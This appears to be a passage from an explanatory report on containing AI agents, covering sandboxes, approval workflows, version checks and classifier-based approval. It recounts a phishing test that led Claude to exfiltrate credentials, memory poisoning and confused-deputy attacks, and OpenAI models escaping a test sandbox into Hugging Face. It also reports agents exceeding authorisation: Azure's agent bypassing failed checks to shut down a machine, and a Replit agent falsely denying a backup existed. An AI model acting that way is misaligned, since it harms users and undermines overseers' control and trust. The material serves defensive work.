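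Silverlock would also shorten the list during a run. In his "trust ratchet", the agent loses some of its permissions before it reads protected data, and nothing can restore them until a new task begins. The harness holds the data back until every control has confirmed the change. He gives the example of a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. At first the agent may also contact the processor's support desk, but it loses that permission before it sees the report. If it then follows an instruction planted in a ledger to attach the full account history to a support case, the harness blocks the attempt.

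The firm's merge agent could similarly install its packages first, then lose access to the package store before reading any customer data. But if it found at pair 200 that it needed another package, the firm would have to start a new task. This could happen often, since agents regularly need new packages mid-task. Silverlock concedes that broad rules will block harmless work. He presents the ratchet as a reference architecture and gives no results from using it.

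The six agencies recommend human approval for outbound network traffic where a mistake would have serious consequences. The firm could require approval for each new destination or function and let ordinary requests to approved ones proceed, so that staff don't have to approve every package download.

### An attack through the user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by emailing an employee a prompt and asking for help running it. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions for Claude Code, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

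Anthropic's models do much better on tests in which outsiders plant the instructions. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5 to 6 per cent succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In the phishing exercise, though, the instructions came from the user, and the model's defences depend heavily on what the user appears to want. A classifier that detects requests the user did not make would not have flagged these instructions. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

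The exercise is good evidence that training and classifiers can fail almost every time against a particular request. For that request p(e) is close to 1, and only a smaller R will help. The exercise used one prompt, and Anthropic does not name the model, so the result does not show that phishing works 96 per cent of the time in general.

Anthropic identifies two limits that would have protected the credentials whatever Claude or the employee intended. If the sandbox had not had access to the credentials folder, Claude would have had no credentials to send. If the network had blocked the outside address, the credentials would have stayed on the computer. An organisation that sets both limits is still protected if it gets one wrong.

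### What remains in shared memory

After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in Slack for discussion. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the researchers had unintentionally made the prompt available to them. The researchers then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the harness makes available in later sessions. Discarding a sandbox can leave this memory intact. Microsoft's agent, for example, came across a credential in a customer's code repository and repeated it in its report. It also stored the credential in its memory, along with a warning that it must not be used. The warning was sensible, but the credential was now in two more places, and no procedure for replacing keys covered either of them.

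A credential broker does not prevent this either, because the agent read the secret as ordinary data and never used it to log in. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees them. Such a filter can remove only the secrets it recognises, so a password that looks like an ordinary word may get through.

Planted instructions can persist in the same way. Anthropic warns that an instruction saved in an agent's memory, project notes or working folder will return every time the agent starts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists memory poisoning as one of its ten risks and cites an attack on Google Gemini's memory.

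Suppose the merge agent believes the customer who falsely claimed his neighbour's account, and saves a note to memory that the two addresses belong to one person. A reviewer rejects the merge and the firm discards the sandbox. A month later the agent proposes the merge again, this time based on that note. The new reviewer doesn't see the customer's suspicious request and may take the note for an established fact.

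The firm can reduce this risk by recording where each memory came from and deleting those that arose from rejected changes. Anthropic expects checks on stored text at the start of a session to become more common. Silverlock would also start a task with reduced permissions if the software cannot classify the memory it loads. The simplest option is to give the merge agent no memory between runs, though it would also lose any genuine lessons.

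### Borrowing a shared agent's authority

Departments often share one agent with one set of connections. If the agent can do things that some of its users are not allowed to do, those users may be able to get them done by asking the agent. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs updates has broad permission to change files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, although that person had no authority to delete them.

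Such misuse is hard to detect. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit records show a trusted agent doing its normal job.

Under Microsoft's rule, the system may narrow the requester's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Microsoft distinguishes four roles. Readers can watch the agent, users can chat with it, operators can manage shared settings, and administrators can approve or delegate powerful actions. Before the model starts work, the system uses the requester's role to determine which tools the harness loads, which memory is visible and which credentials the proxy may insert. Ordinary users cannot change shared behaviour, because something they taught the agent could later influence an administrator's session.

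Access is harder to control when people with different permissions share a conversation. Suppose a manager and a clerk at the invented firm share an agent in a chat channel, and only the manager may see payment histories. The agent uses those histories to summarise a dispute, and the clerk asks a question about it. If the agent answers with the manager's permissions, it reveals private data to the clerk. If it uses only the permissions that both people have, it becomes much less useful to the manager. Saving an answer for the manager and later showing it to the clerk would leak the same data.

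Silverlock does not believe anyone can build a complete solution yet. One approach is to label each piece of data with the permissions needed to see it, but the labels may be lost when the model combines several pieces into one sentence. He cites a test of simulated office work in which agents violated privacy rules at rates between 15.8 and 50.9 per cent. For now, the firm can give the manager and the clerk separate sessions, which avoids the leak but removes the shared conversation.

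Clinton prefers to avoid the ambiguity. At Anthropic, an agent either has its own narrow account for a single job or uses the credentials of an employee who is present and accountable. He warns against agents that use a person's authority in systems that person is not watching. The merge agent fits the first type because its job is narrow and stays the same no matter who starts it.

### Tests that reached a real company

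The people who set a sandbox's limits can be wrong about what it can reach. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached the platform's production database. OpenAI had believed that the test environment was highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages through an internal service.

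According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is now building more isolated sandboxes, along with network controls intended to prevent one compromised service alone from opening a way to the internet. It also now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. It has since set clearer rules on who must respond to alerts and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

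OpenAI had asked the models to attack software and had reduced their safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how often an agent merging customer records would attempt anything similar. But it shows that a service the sandbox may contact is part of the boundary, and the firm should protect its package store as such.

To allow for such failures, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Anthropic's own practice is less restrictive. Clinton argues that refusing requests for agents is also risky, because employees will connect them anyway, without monitoring or an off switch.

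On a strict reading of the agencies' advice, the invented firm should not use an agent for its merges, because customer records are sensitive. Clinton would ask what the agent reads, what it can do, how much damage it could cause and whether the firm would notice. Using a copy of the records, keeping keys out of the sandbox and allowing only a few narrow routes out limit what the agent can do and the damage it could cause, but the agent still reads the notes field, where any customer can write text. Both the agencies and Clinton recommend starting with limited access and expanding it only after watching how the agent behaves.

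## Moving a finished change into production

The invented firm's agent submits its list of 400 merges to the promotion service through one of the few routes out of the sandbox. As before, the agent finishes on Friday and a manager reads the list on Monday. By then, 60 customers have signed up and staff have corrected a few records, so a merge that was right on Friday may be wrong by the time the service applies it.

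### The seven steps

1. Freeze the proposal. The service stores the list where the agent cannot change it and computes its hash, which would come out differently if anyone altered an entry.
2. Compute the difference. A program outside the sandbox compares the agent's copy of the data with the state it started from, and checks that the 400 merges account for every change.
3. Run deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same input. One might reject a list that uses any record twice, and another a merge that leaves an order without an owner.
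4. Confirm that production has not moved on. The service looks for live records that have changed since the agent read them.
5. Apply the change as a unit, so that a crash cannot leave half of it in place.
6. Verify the result by reading the live database.
7. Log the proposal, the approval, the result and the previous contents of every record that changed.

The manager approves the list after the deterministic checks and before the service reads the live records. If the manager removes an entry, the shorter list gets a new hash and goes through the checks again.

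The program has to compare the agent's copy with Friday's starting state. If it used Monday's live database, the 60 new customers would look like deletions because they are missing from the agent's copy.

Verification and logging should not depend on the agent's own account. The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses agents to help run its instruments. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise that an agent's plan, remembered approval or statement that it has finished must never replace the record of what was authorised and executed. An agent's account can be wrong, as when the Replit agent falsely claimed that no backup existed. Rather than rely on the agent's report, the firm's service can count the customers and orders itself and cancel the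 database transaction if a total is wrong.

### Why a separate service applies the change

An agent with the password for the live database could carry out all seven steps itself, but it could also skip any of them. A service outside the sandbox keeps the password away from the agent and runs checks that the agent cannot edit. The service can also test each merge against data the agent isn't allowed to read, such as payment disputes, and it still works on Monday if the firm has already discarded the sandbox.

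The service should accept a list of merges and apply them through its own procedure. If it ran the agent's script on the live database, the agent's code would be running in production with the service's password, and the sandbox would provide little protection.

This arrangement concentrates risk in the service, which now holds a key that can delete customers. Besides capping each batch, the firm should keep the service's procedure short and test it more thoroughly than anything in the sandbox.

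### The version rule

Suppose each customer record carries a version number, which the database raises by one whenever anyone edits the record. The agent's copy preserves the numbers as they stood on Friday. For a merge m, let D(m) be the set of records that m relied on, including the two it will change. The service accepts m only if:

current version of r = version of r that the agent saw, for every record r in D(m)

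Over the weekend, staff edit two of the 800 records in the list. The two records belong to different merges, both of them correct. In one record, a clerk enters a customer's new phone number, which raises the record from version 7 to version 8. The merge would have copied Friday's number into the surviving record and lost the new one. In the other, a clerk fixes a misspelt surname. The service returns both merges for rework and applies the other 398.

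The firm then has 49,662 customers (50,000 + 60 − 398). A verification step that checked for 49,600, the figure in the original plan, would wrongly report a fault.

For the rework, the agent gets a fresh copy of the four records and decides again. It may well propose the same two merges, but the manager must approve them again because the first approval was based on older data.

All 12 wrong merges are among the 398, unless the manager has removed them. The merge of the father's and son's records passes the version rule because nobody edited either record over the weekend. The rule detects out-of-date evidence but not the agent's mistakes in judging evidence.

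Programmers call this approach optimistic concurrency control, because everyone works freely and the system looks for conflicts only at the end. The firm could instead have locked the 800 records from Friday until Monday, but then the clerk could not have entered the new phone number. The service still needs a brief lock at the end, because it has to compare the versions and write the merge in one transaction. Otherwise, a clerk could save an edit between the comparison and the write.

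The choice of unit greatly affects how much work comes back. A unit can't be smaller than one merge, since deleting one record without updating the other would lose a customer's details. The whole list could be a unit, but then a single edit would return all 400 merges. If each of the 800 records has a 1 in 400 chance of an edit before Monday, staff will edit two on average, and the chance that they edit none is 0.9975⁸⁰⁰, or about 13.5 per cent. Treating each merge separately is safe here because no record belongs to two pairs.

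A version number can also cause needless refusals. If a customer unsubscribes from a newsletter, the number rises even though the merge did not depend on that setting. The firm can avoid this by comparing a hash of only the fields that the agent used.

The rule also works between agents. Liu and colleagues point out that agents' branches must eventually be reconciled with each other as well as with the main database. If a second agent has been correcting addresses on its own branch, whichever agent submits its changes to production later will fail the version check wherever their changes overlap.

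### Evidence that the change does not alter

A simpler service might check only the records it is about to write. That check would have caught both of the weekend's edits, but it would miss other conflicts.

Suppose the agent wants to merge Catherine Lee's record into Katherine Lee's. The agent's evidence is an order on Katherine's record that went to Catherine's address. The merge will not change that order, which already belongs to the surviving record. On Saturday a clerk corrects the order because the warehouse typed the wrong address. This does not change the version of either customer record, so a check of only the records being written would let the merge through, even though its evidence is gone. If D(m) includes the order, the service sends the merge back.

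Fu and colleagues propose that every action declare what it read, what it will write, its assumptions and the versions it depends on. They also want systems to detect conflicts between plans, permissions and users' requirements. For example, the firm might decide on Saturday to let customers keep separate accounts for business and private purchases. That decision would change no customer record, but it would make some merges wrong. The firm could give its merging policy a version number and include the policy in D(m). Fu and colleagues present this as an open problem and do not offer a working system.

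Compiling D(m) is difficult in practice. If the agent writes the list itself, it may leave something out. A log of its database queries will be complete but may be far too broad. If the agent's script loaded all 50,000 records before comparing any, every merge would appear to depend on every customer, and an edit to any record would send back every merge. The firm can get a usable log by having the script fetch the evidence for one pair at a time.

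Comparing version numbers also cannot detect new records. The agent may have merged two records partly because no other customer had the same phone number. If one of the 60 new customers has that number, the agent's reasoning no longer holds, even though every record in D(m) is unchanged. To catch this, the service has to repeat the agent's search on the live data and compare the results.

### Drafts and preconditions in OpenPort

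Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway that stands between agents and an application and follows much of this procedure. An agent's request to change something normally produces only a draft, which has no effect until an operator approves it and the gateway executes it. The agent's credentials must not be enough to approve a high-risk draft. An organisation can let particular tools execute automatically for a limited time, but it has to enable this explicitly.

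For high-risk changes, the agent first asks for a preflight, in which the gateway works out what the request would do. If t is the tool, x the contents of the request and I(t, x) a summary of its impact, the gateway returns:

h = H(t, x, I(t, x))

H is a hash function. When the organisation's policy requires a preflight, the gateway executes a request only if it matches h. This prevents an agent from obtaining clearance for 388 merges and then sending 400, the weakness Silverlock identified in DPoP.

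An optional feature called State Witness also checks the state of production. A function W(t, x) returns a small snapshot of the relevant live state, such as version numbers, and the gateway attaches w = H(W(t, x)) to the draft. At execution, the gateway computes w again. If the result differs, the gateway blocks execution, and the agent has to run a new preflight and get a new approval.

How much this protects depends on what the developer includes in W. If W returns only the versions of the two customer records, the gateway misses the corrected order in the Lees' case, just as the simpler service does.

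OpenPort also gives each intended change a fixed identifier, called an idempotency key, so a repeated request does not merge the records twice. Every execution must refer to exactly one draft, so an investigator can trace each change back to a proposal.

The published tests cover only part of this. Version 0.1.0 passed 20 unit tests, including tests of drafts and approval, and handled 80 malformed requests without a server error. But Zhu and colleagues had not yet tested State Witness or the handling of repeated requests, the features the firm's merges need most. The sample software also keeps its drafts and its record of completed requests in memory by default. A restart would erase the record of merges already made, so a repeated request could run a second time.

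### Changes that span several systems

A transaction covers a single database, but the firm may also keep customer records in a search index that staff use to find them. If the service updates the database first, staff can search for a customer and try to open a record that no longer exists. If the service crashes before updating the index, the mismatch remains.

*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this. Chronos first writes the new versions to every store in a form that readers cannot see. Once all the stores have saved them, it publishes the merge by updating one entry in a relational database, so readers see either the old state everywhere or the new state everywhere. It works with PostgreSQL, the search database Qdrant and several other stores. In its developers' tests, queries took 1.12 to 1.75 times as long as on the same stores without versioning.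 It also completed all five BranchBench workloads, which none of the systems in the original comparison had done.

Every query to a table that Chronos manages must go through Chronos's own software, which selects the right version of each record. If the firm has an old billing program that connects directly to the database, that program would retrieve several versions of one customer's record, with no way to tell which was current. The firm would have to change every such program before it could rely on Chronos.

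### Code and business data

For code, the pull request already covers most of the promotion procedure. Software shows what changed and runs the project's tests, a colleague reviews the change, and the version-control system merges it if nobody else has edited the same lines.

Code that merges without conflicts may still fail. One developer may rename a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file. The edits are on different lines, so the merge succeeds, but the program fails. Running a good set of tests on the merged version will usually reveal the problem within minutes.

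Business data seldom has tests of this kind. Suppose the agent correctly merges two records for the same customer, each with a credit limit of £5,000 and an unpaid balance of £3,000. Nobody has edited either record since Friday, and every order keeps an owner. But the customer now owes £6,000 against a limit of £5,000, so the ordering program rejects the next purchase. The service could have caught this only if somebody had added a check that the balance stays within the limit.

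Some rules concern where a value came from, which the stored data alone may not show. An ordinary database constraint would accept an invented business expense with a valid date and amount, so Ang and colleagues' data flow rules trace each expense back to a receipt.

Even good tests cover only the rules their writers thought of. Fu and colleagues warn that passing the tests doesn't mean meeting the full specification. They suggest attaching evidence to each accepted action, listing the checks it passed, the assumptions it preserved, the parts nobody tested and the remaining risks. For the merges, this evidence might show that the service checked order ownership and credit limits but could not check whether two people with the same name and address are the same person, so the manager would know to look at those cases.

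### How Replit publishes changes

Replit's current design stops the agent from modifying the production database. According to Replit, the agent can still read live data for most apps, but only through a read replica, a copy that follows the production database and accepts no changes.

The agent can still affect production indirectly by changing the structure of the development database, for example by adding or deleting a column. Replit applies such changes to the production database when the user publishes the app. It first warns about changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of production with the new structure, and requires the user to approve the changes. This promotion procedure is a great improvement on the single database that Lemkin's agent was using.

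A program that compares the old and new database structures cannot distinguish a renamed column from a deletion followed by an addition. If the agent renames the column `phone` to `mobile`, the comparison shows only that one column has gone and another has appeared. Replit therefore asks the user, and it drops the old column's data unless the user confirms the rename. In the invented firm, one wrong answer could erase 50,000 phone numbers. A careful user would first test the change on the temporary copy and check the phone numbers there.

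Publishing does not copy row edits into production, although the user can choose to copy the development data when first publishing. If the firm used Replit, 400 merges made in the development database would stay there. The agent could instead write a merging feature into the app. Once published, the app connects to the production database with its own credentials, so the agent's code can change live customer records. The restriction on the agent does not cover programs the agent has written, so a reviewer has to treat a code change that touches the database as a change to the data too.

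Some older apps also lacked full separation because, when a user copied an app, Replit's earlier system copied its database address too. Both apps and their published versions then used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, about eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

### Releasing to a small share first

When programmers are unsure about a new version of an app, they often do a canary release, giving it to a small share of users first and watching for errors. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) recommends this for changes that agents make to their own prompts, memory and tools. The operator limits the release, for example by the number of users or the types of data involved, and decides beforehand what result will stop it and who has the authority to stop it. The update must not change during the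 trial, because the changed version would not have passed the earlier checks.

This advice applies to customer records only by analogy. Lonkar's one experiment was a simulation with invented data, and it tested the statistical checks that come before the release. For agents that modify records, Lonkar suggests that a trial without live effects, or one in which a person approves each action, may be more suitable than a live release.

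The firm could still apply 20 of its 398 merges and wait before applying the rest. At most 20 customers would lose their record in the first batch. But a small batch is a weak test of the rest. If 12 of the 398 merges are wrong, a random batch of 20 has about a 53 per cent chance of including none of them. For a random batch of 80, the chance falls to about 6.5 per cent.

A wrong merge in the first batch is a useful warning only if somebody notices it. A faulty app version produces errors within minutes, but the father and son may not learn that their records were merged until the next invoice arrives. The firm should therefore wait at least one billing cycle, then rerun the version check on the remaining merges, because staff will have edited more records by then.

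### Emails, payments and other outside effects

The firm wants to email each customer whose records it merges. If the agent's script sends the emails from the sandbox, customers will hear about merges that the manager may reject. The script should instead write each email to a queue and link it to its merge. When the service applies a merge, it releases the email in the same transaction. The firm then sends 398 emails, and the emails for the two merges that came back for rework stay in the queue. The program that empties the queue still needs a fixed identifier for each email, so that it doesn't send any email twice if it restarts after a crash.

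A queue is less convenient when the agent needs an answer. Suppose a customer has paid a membership fee on both records and the agent is trying to refund one payment. The payment company issues a receipt number only after making the refund, so the agent cannot enter the number on Friday. The firm can mark the refund as pending and let the service add the number later. OpenPort similarly lets an agent check the status of its draft until the gateway has executed it.

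Once an email or a payment has left the queue, the firm can no longer reverse it. A reversal leaves things as they would have been without the change, as when the firm deletes an email that is still in the queue. After that, the firm can only take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one. If it refunds the wrong customer, it can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse, and even if they return it, their bank statement will show both payments. If it emails someone's address to the wrong person, it can apologise, but the recipient will still know the address.

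A saga is a long-established database mechanism that divides a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. Ang and colleagues note that the steps all take place in one shared version of the data. Other people can therefore see the result of the first step, and act on it, before a later step fails.

A merge also becomes harder to undo as time passes. The service's log holds the previous contents of the father's and son's records, so an hour after the merge the firm can restore them. Three weeks later, somebody has placed an order under the merged record. Restoring the old records does not show whether the father or the son placed it, so an employee has to ask.

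Lonkar advises operators to identify irreversible actions before they enable a change and to control those actions more strictly. This suggests sending the emails last, after the firm has verified the merges. But an email announcing that two accounts are now one is the quickest way for the father or the son to discover the mistake. In a limited release, the firm should probably send the first 20 emails as soon as it has verified the corresponding merges, and read the replies before it applies the remaining merges.

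## Deciding which changes need approval

On Monday the manager makes one decision about a finished list. The agent's searches and test runs needed no approval because they could not harm production from inside the sandbox, so the manager can focus on the merges.

### Judging a command or its result

The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command that runs instructions stored in the project. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell whether those instructions delete just the files that the computer can regenerate or also delete the source code and its history.

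A finished change gives the reviewer more evidence. For each merge, the manager can see both records before and after the change, the orders the agent relied on, and the results of the automatic checks. The manager then judges whether the two records describe the same person, which takes no knowledge of commands. A program outside the sandbox should assemble this evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which harmless-looking summaries exploit reviewers' tendency to trust a machine's account.

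*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) applies the same idea to files. Its filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area, shows the agent a summary after each command, and lets the user review the remaining changes before committing them. The user's review matters because agents don't always undo harmful changes themselves. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and left the agent to undo the damage. The harm remained in 36 of them.

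### What the approval figures measure

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every command or edit. Anthropic found in its usage data that they approved roughly 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

Neither number proves that people review carelessly. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of all commands. An approval rate doesn't show how many decisions were right. To measure that, somebody has to test reviewers with commands known to be bad.

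Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission prompts by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 per cent of the time. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because nearly all of them are harmless. However, the testers had no project of their own at risk and may have cared less than a developer would. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces the prompts.

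People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve each action let through 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. The higher share of bad actions may explain part of the difference, since people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. An office reviewer's work is probably closer to Anthropic's experiment, with one bad request in a long run of good ones.

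Users also treat larger decisions differently, rejecting 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This fits the argument for reviewing finished work only loosely, because a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different feature, and a plan describes work that the agent has not yet done.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that an operating-system sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use, because the software prompts developers only when Claude tries to reach something outside the sandbox. The figure does not show that agents did less harm or that developers read the remaining prompts more carefully.

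Fewer prompts could still improve safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so that a system which refers more actions to a person can end up less safe. If the decline in Anthropic's experiment holds elsewhere, a developer who meets a dangerous command early in the session is more than three times as likely to stop it as one who has answered 50 prompts. But even the early rate was only 17 per cent, so cutting the number of prompts does not make each prompt a dependable control.

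Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often when they see it going wrong. This approach suits a sandbox, where the user can discard whatever the agent did before the interruption, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

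### How auto mode replaces the person

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a separate model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without the classifier.
2. For anything else, including shell commands, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. The software leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous, and the results of its tools, which might contain planted instructions.
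3. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a slower second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The second stage exists because the first one alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. With both stages, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent, or about 40 of 10,000 actions drawn from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

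The classifier missed about nine of 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, meaning that it tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. That is a miss rate of about 17 per cent and a catch rate of about 83 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. People make such mistakes too, but a person who is unsure can ask what the user meant.

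In later tests, auto mode did better than people who click through prompts. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans.

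### Approving what a command did

The command in the testers' prompt was plainly dangerous, but auto mode does worse when the danger lies in a program that the command runs. In Wu and colleagues' 102 tasks with a hidden harm, 62.7 per cent of the runs under auto mode ended in damage. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so this is not the rate a Claude Code customer should expect.

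Caper, the researchers' own system, runs each command before anyone approves it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state; if not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and changed nothing else, the share of runs with damage fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent.

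In one task, the user asked for a database migration, which updates the structure of the tables. The command that performed it also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for exactly that command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

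Better evidence also reduced needless refusals, because a strict approver given only the command has to refuse a lot of safe work. Each dangerous task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approving model blocked 61.8 per cent of these twins without the report and 1 per cent with it.

Caper depends on the separation between sandbox and production. It can run a doubtful command first only because it can undo the result, and it switches off the network because it could not take back a request once sent. Wu and colleagues add that a program might detect the test and behave differently later. Caper's report also would not reveal that the father's and son's records had been wrongly merged, because the firm asked for a merge and the report would show one.

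Anthropic does not rely on auto mode alone, because a probabilistic classifier will sometimes miss harmful commands. In a sandbox without live passwords or open network access, a missed command can damage only the agent's working copy. Anthropic also recommends auto mode where a sandbox is impractical, but a missed command there can affect anything the user has access to. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the company advises users to review Claude's actions themselves.

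### An agent that has to act on production

Some agents cannot do their work on a copy of the production system. Azure SRE Agent, for example, repairs running cloud systems, and restarting a copy of a broken server does not repair the original.

Microsoft had instructed the agent to deallocate certain virtual machines after five safety checks. Deallocating a machine shuts it down and releases the hardware it was using. During one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped and asked for help. Instead it found a past case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, treated the new situation as a match, and shut the machine down. Microsoft does not say what the machine was for or whether shutting it down harmed anyone.

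The access controls described so far would not have prevented this. The agent had permission to deallocate machines because its job required it. A credential broker would have supplied the key, since the request went to the right service for an operation the agent was allowed to perform. The company had an approval policy, but it did not cover the route the agent used.

Two changes would have stopped it. First, software outside the agent could run the five checks and refuse to deallocate anything unless all five passed, counting a check that returned no answer as a failure. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. The agent's memory of an earlier machine would then not affect the outcome. Second, every way of producing the same effect could require the same checks. Microsoft now asks in its own reviews whether an agent can produce an effect through another tool that bypasses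 the intended control.

For now, Microsoft's rule in production is that the agent may read without asking, a person must approve every write, and the system blocks deletions. The company considers the rule safe but crude, because restarting a test server needs the same approval as restarting a payment system. In the invented firm, every merge deletes a record, so the rule, read literally, would block all 400 merges if the agent worked on the live database. The promotion service avoids this because the agent only submits a proposal, and the service deletes the records after approval.

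Microsoft is building a guard to replace the blanket rule. Before an action runs, the guard will score three things together:

- the operation, since a restart does less harm than a deallocation;
- the target, which may be a disposable test machine or one that other systems depend on;
- the evidence, including whether it is current and whether a second source supports it.

The guard will let low-risk actions with good evidence go ahead and send the rest to a person. In the deallocation case, two of the five checks had no result, so the guard should have sent the decision to a person however it assessed the target. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no results. If the guard uses a model for scoring, it will also miss some actions that need approval, and the firm would again need hard limits on what those actions could do.

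### How much autonomy in production

Organisations that publish their practice mostly agree that a person should approve irreversible actions. They disagree about the large middle group of changes, such as restarting a service or correcting a record.

One position is that a person should approve every write to a live system. Du and colleagues, engineers at the Advanced Photon Source, come close to this position. They recommend a harness that can require the operator's approval before any action that changes an instrument's state or cannot be undone. They also put limits inside the tools so that a mistaken call from the agent cannot damage the equipment. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes similar approval controls for agents on computers that many scientists share. Each agent there also acts under its user's identity and privileges, so the facility knows who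 is responsible for an action. Both groups have good reason for caution, since one mistake can break an instrument or disrupt other people's experiments. Neither reports how many errors the approvals have prevented.

According to the Singapore Consensus, commercial platforms now share a design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and continues only after a recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lets the person change the details of an action, as well as accept or refuse it. But the Singapore Consensus also reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a central weakness of approving each action separately.

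Microsoft also objects that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident, and if a person must approve every meaningful one, that person is still operating the system.

Silverlock argues for the second position, autonomy within hard limits. He compares approval prompts to User Account Control in Windows, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. In his view, an approval that people always grant "is not a control". Under his design, people write the task templates and approve only the few high-risk actions that a template marks for approval. They can't lift a restriction during a run, so a tired employee can't remove one by clicking through a prompt.

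This works only if the limits are right, and people may be poor at setting them in advance. In the initial randomised sample of the simulated-day experiment, participants who first wrote four rules for the agent stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action as it came up. A company's security staff would probably write better templates than these participants, and could correct them using records of past runs. But no template can separate the 388 right merges from the 12 wrong ones, because all 400 are the same permitted operation on the same table.

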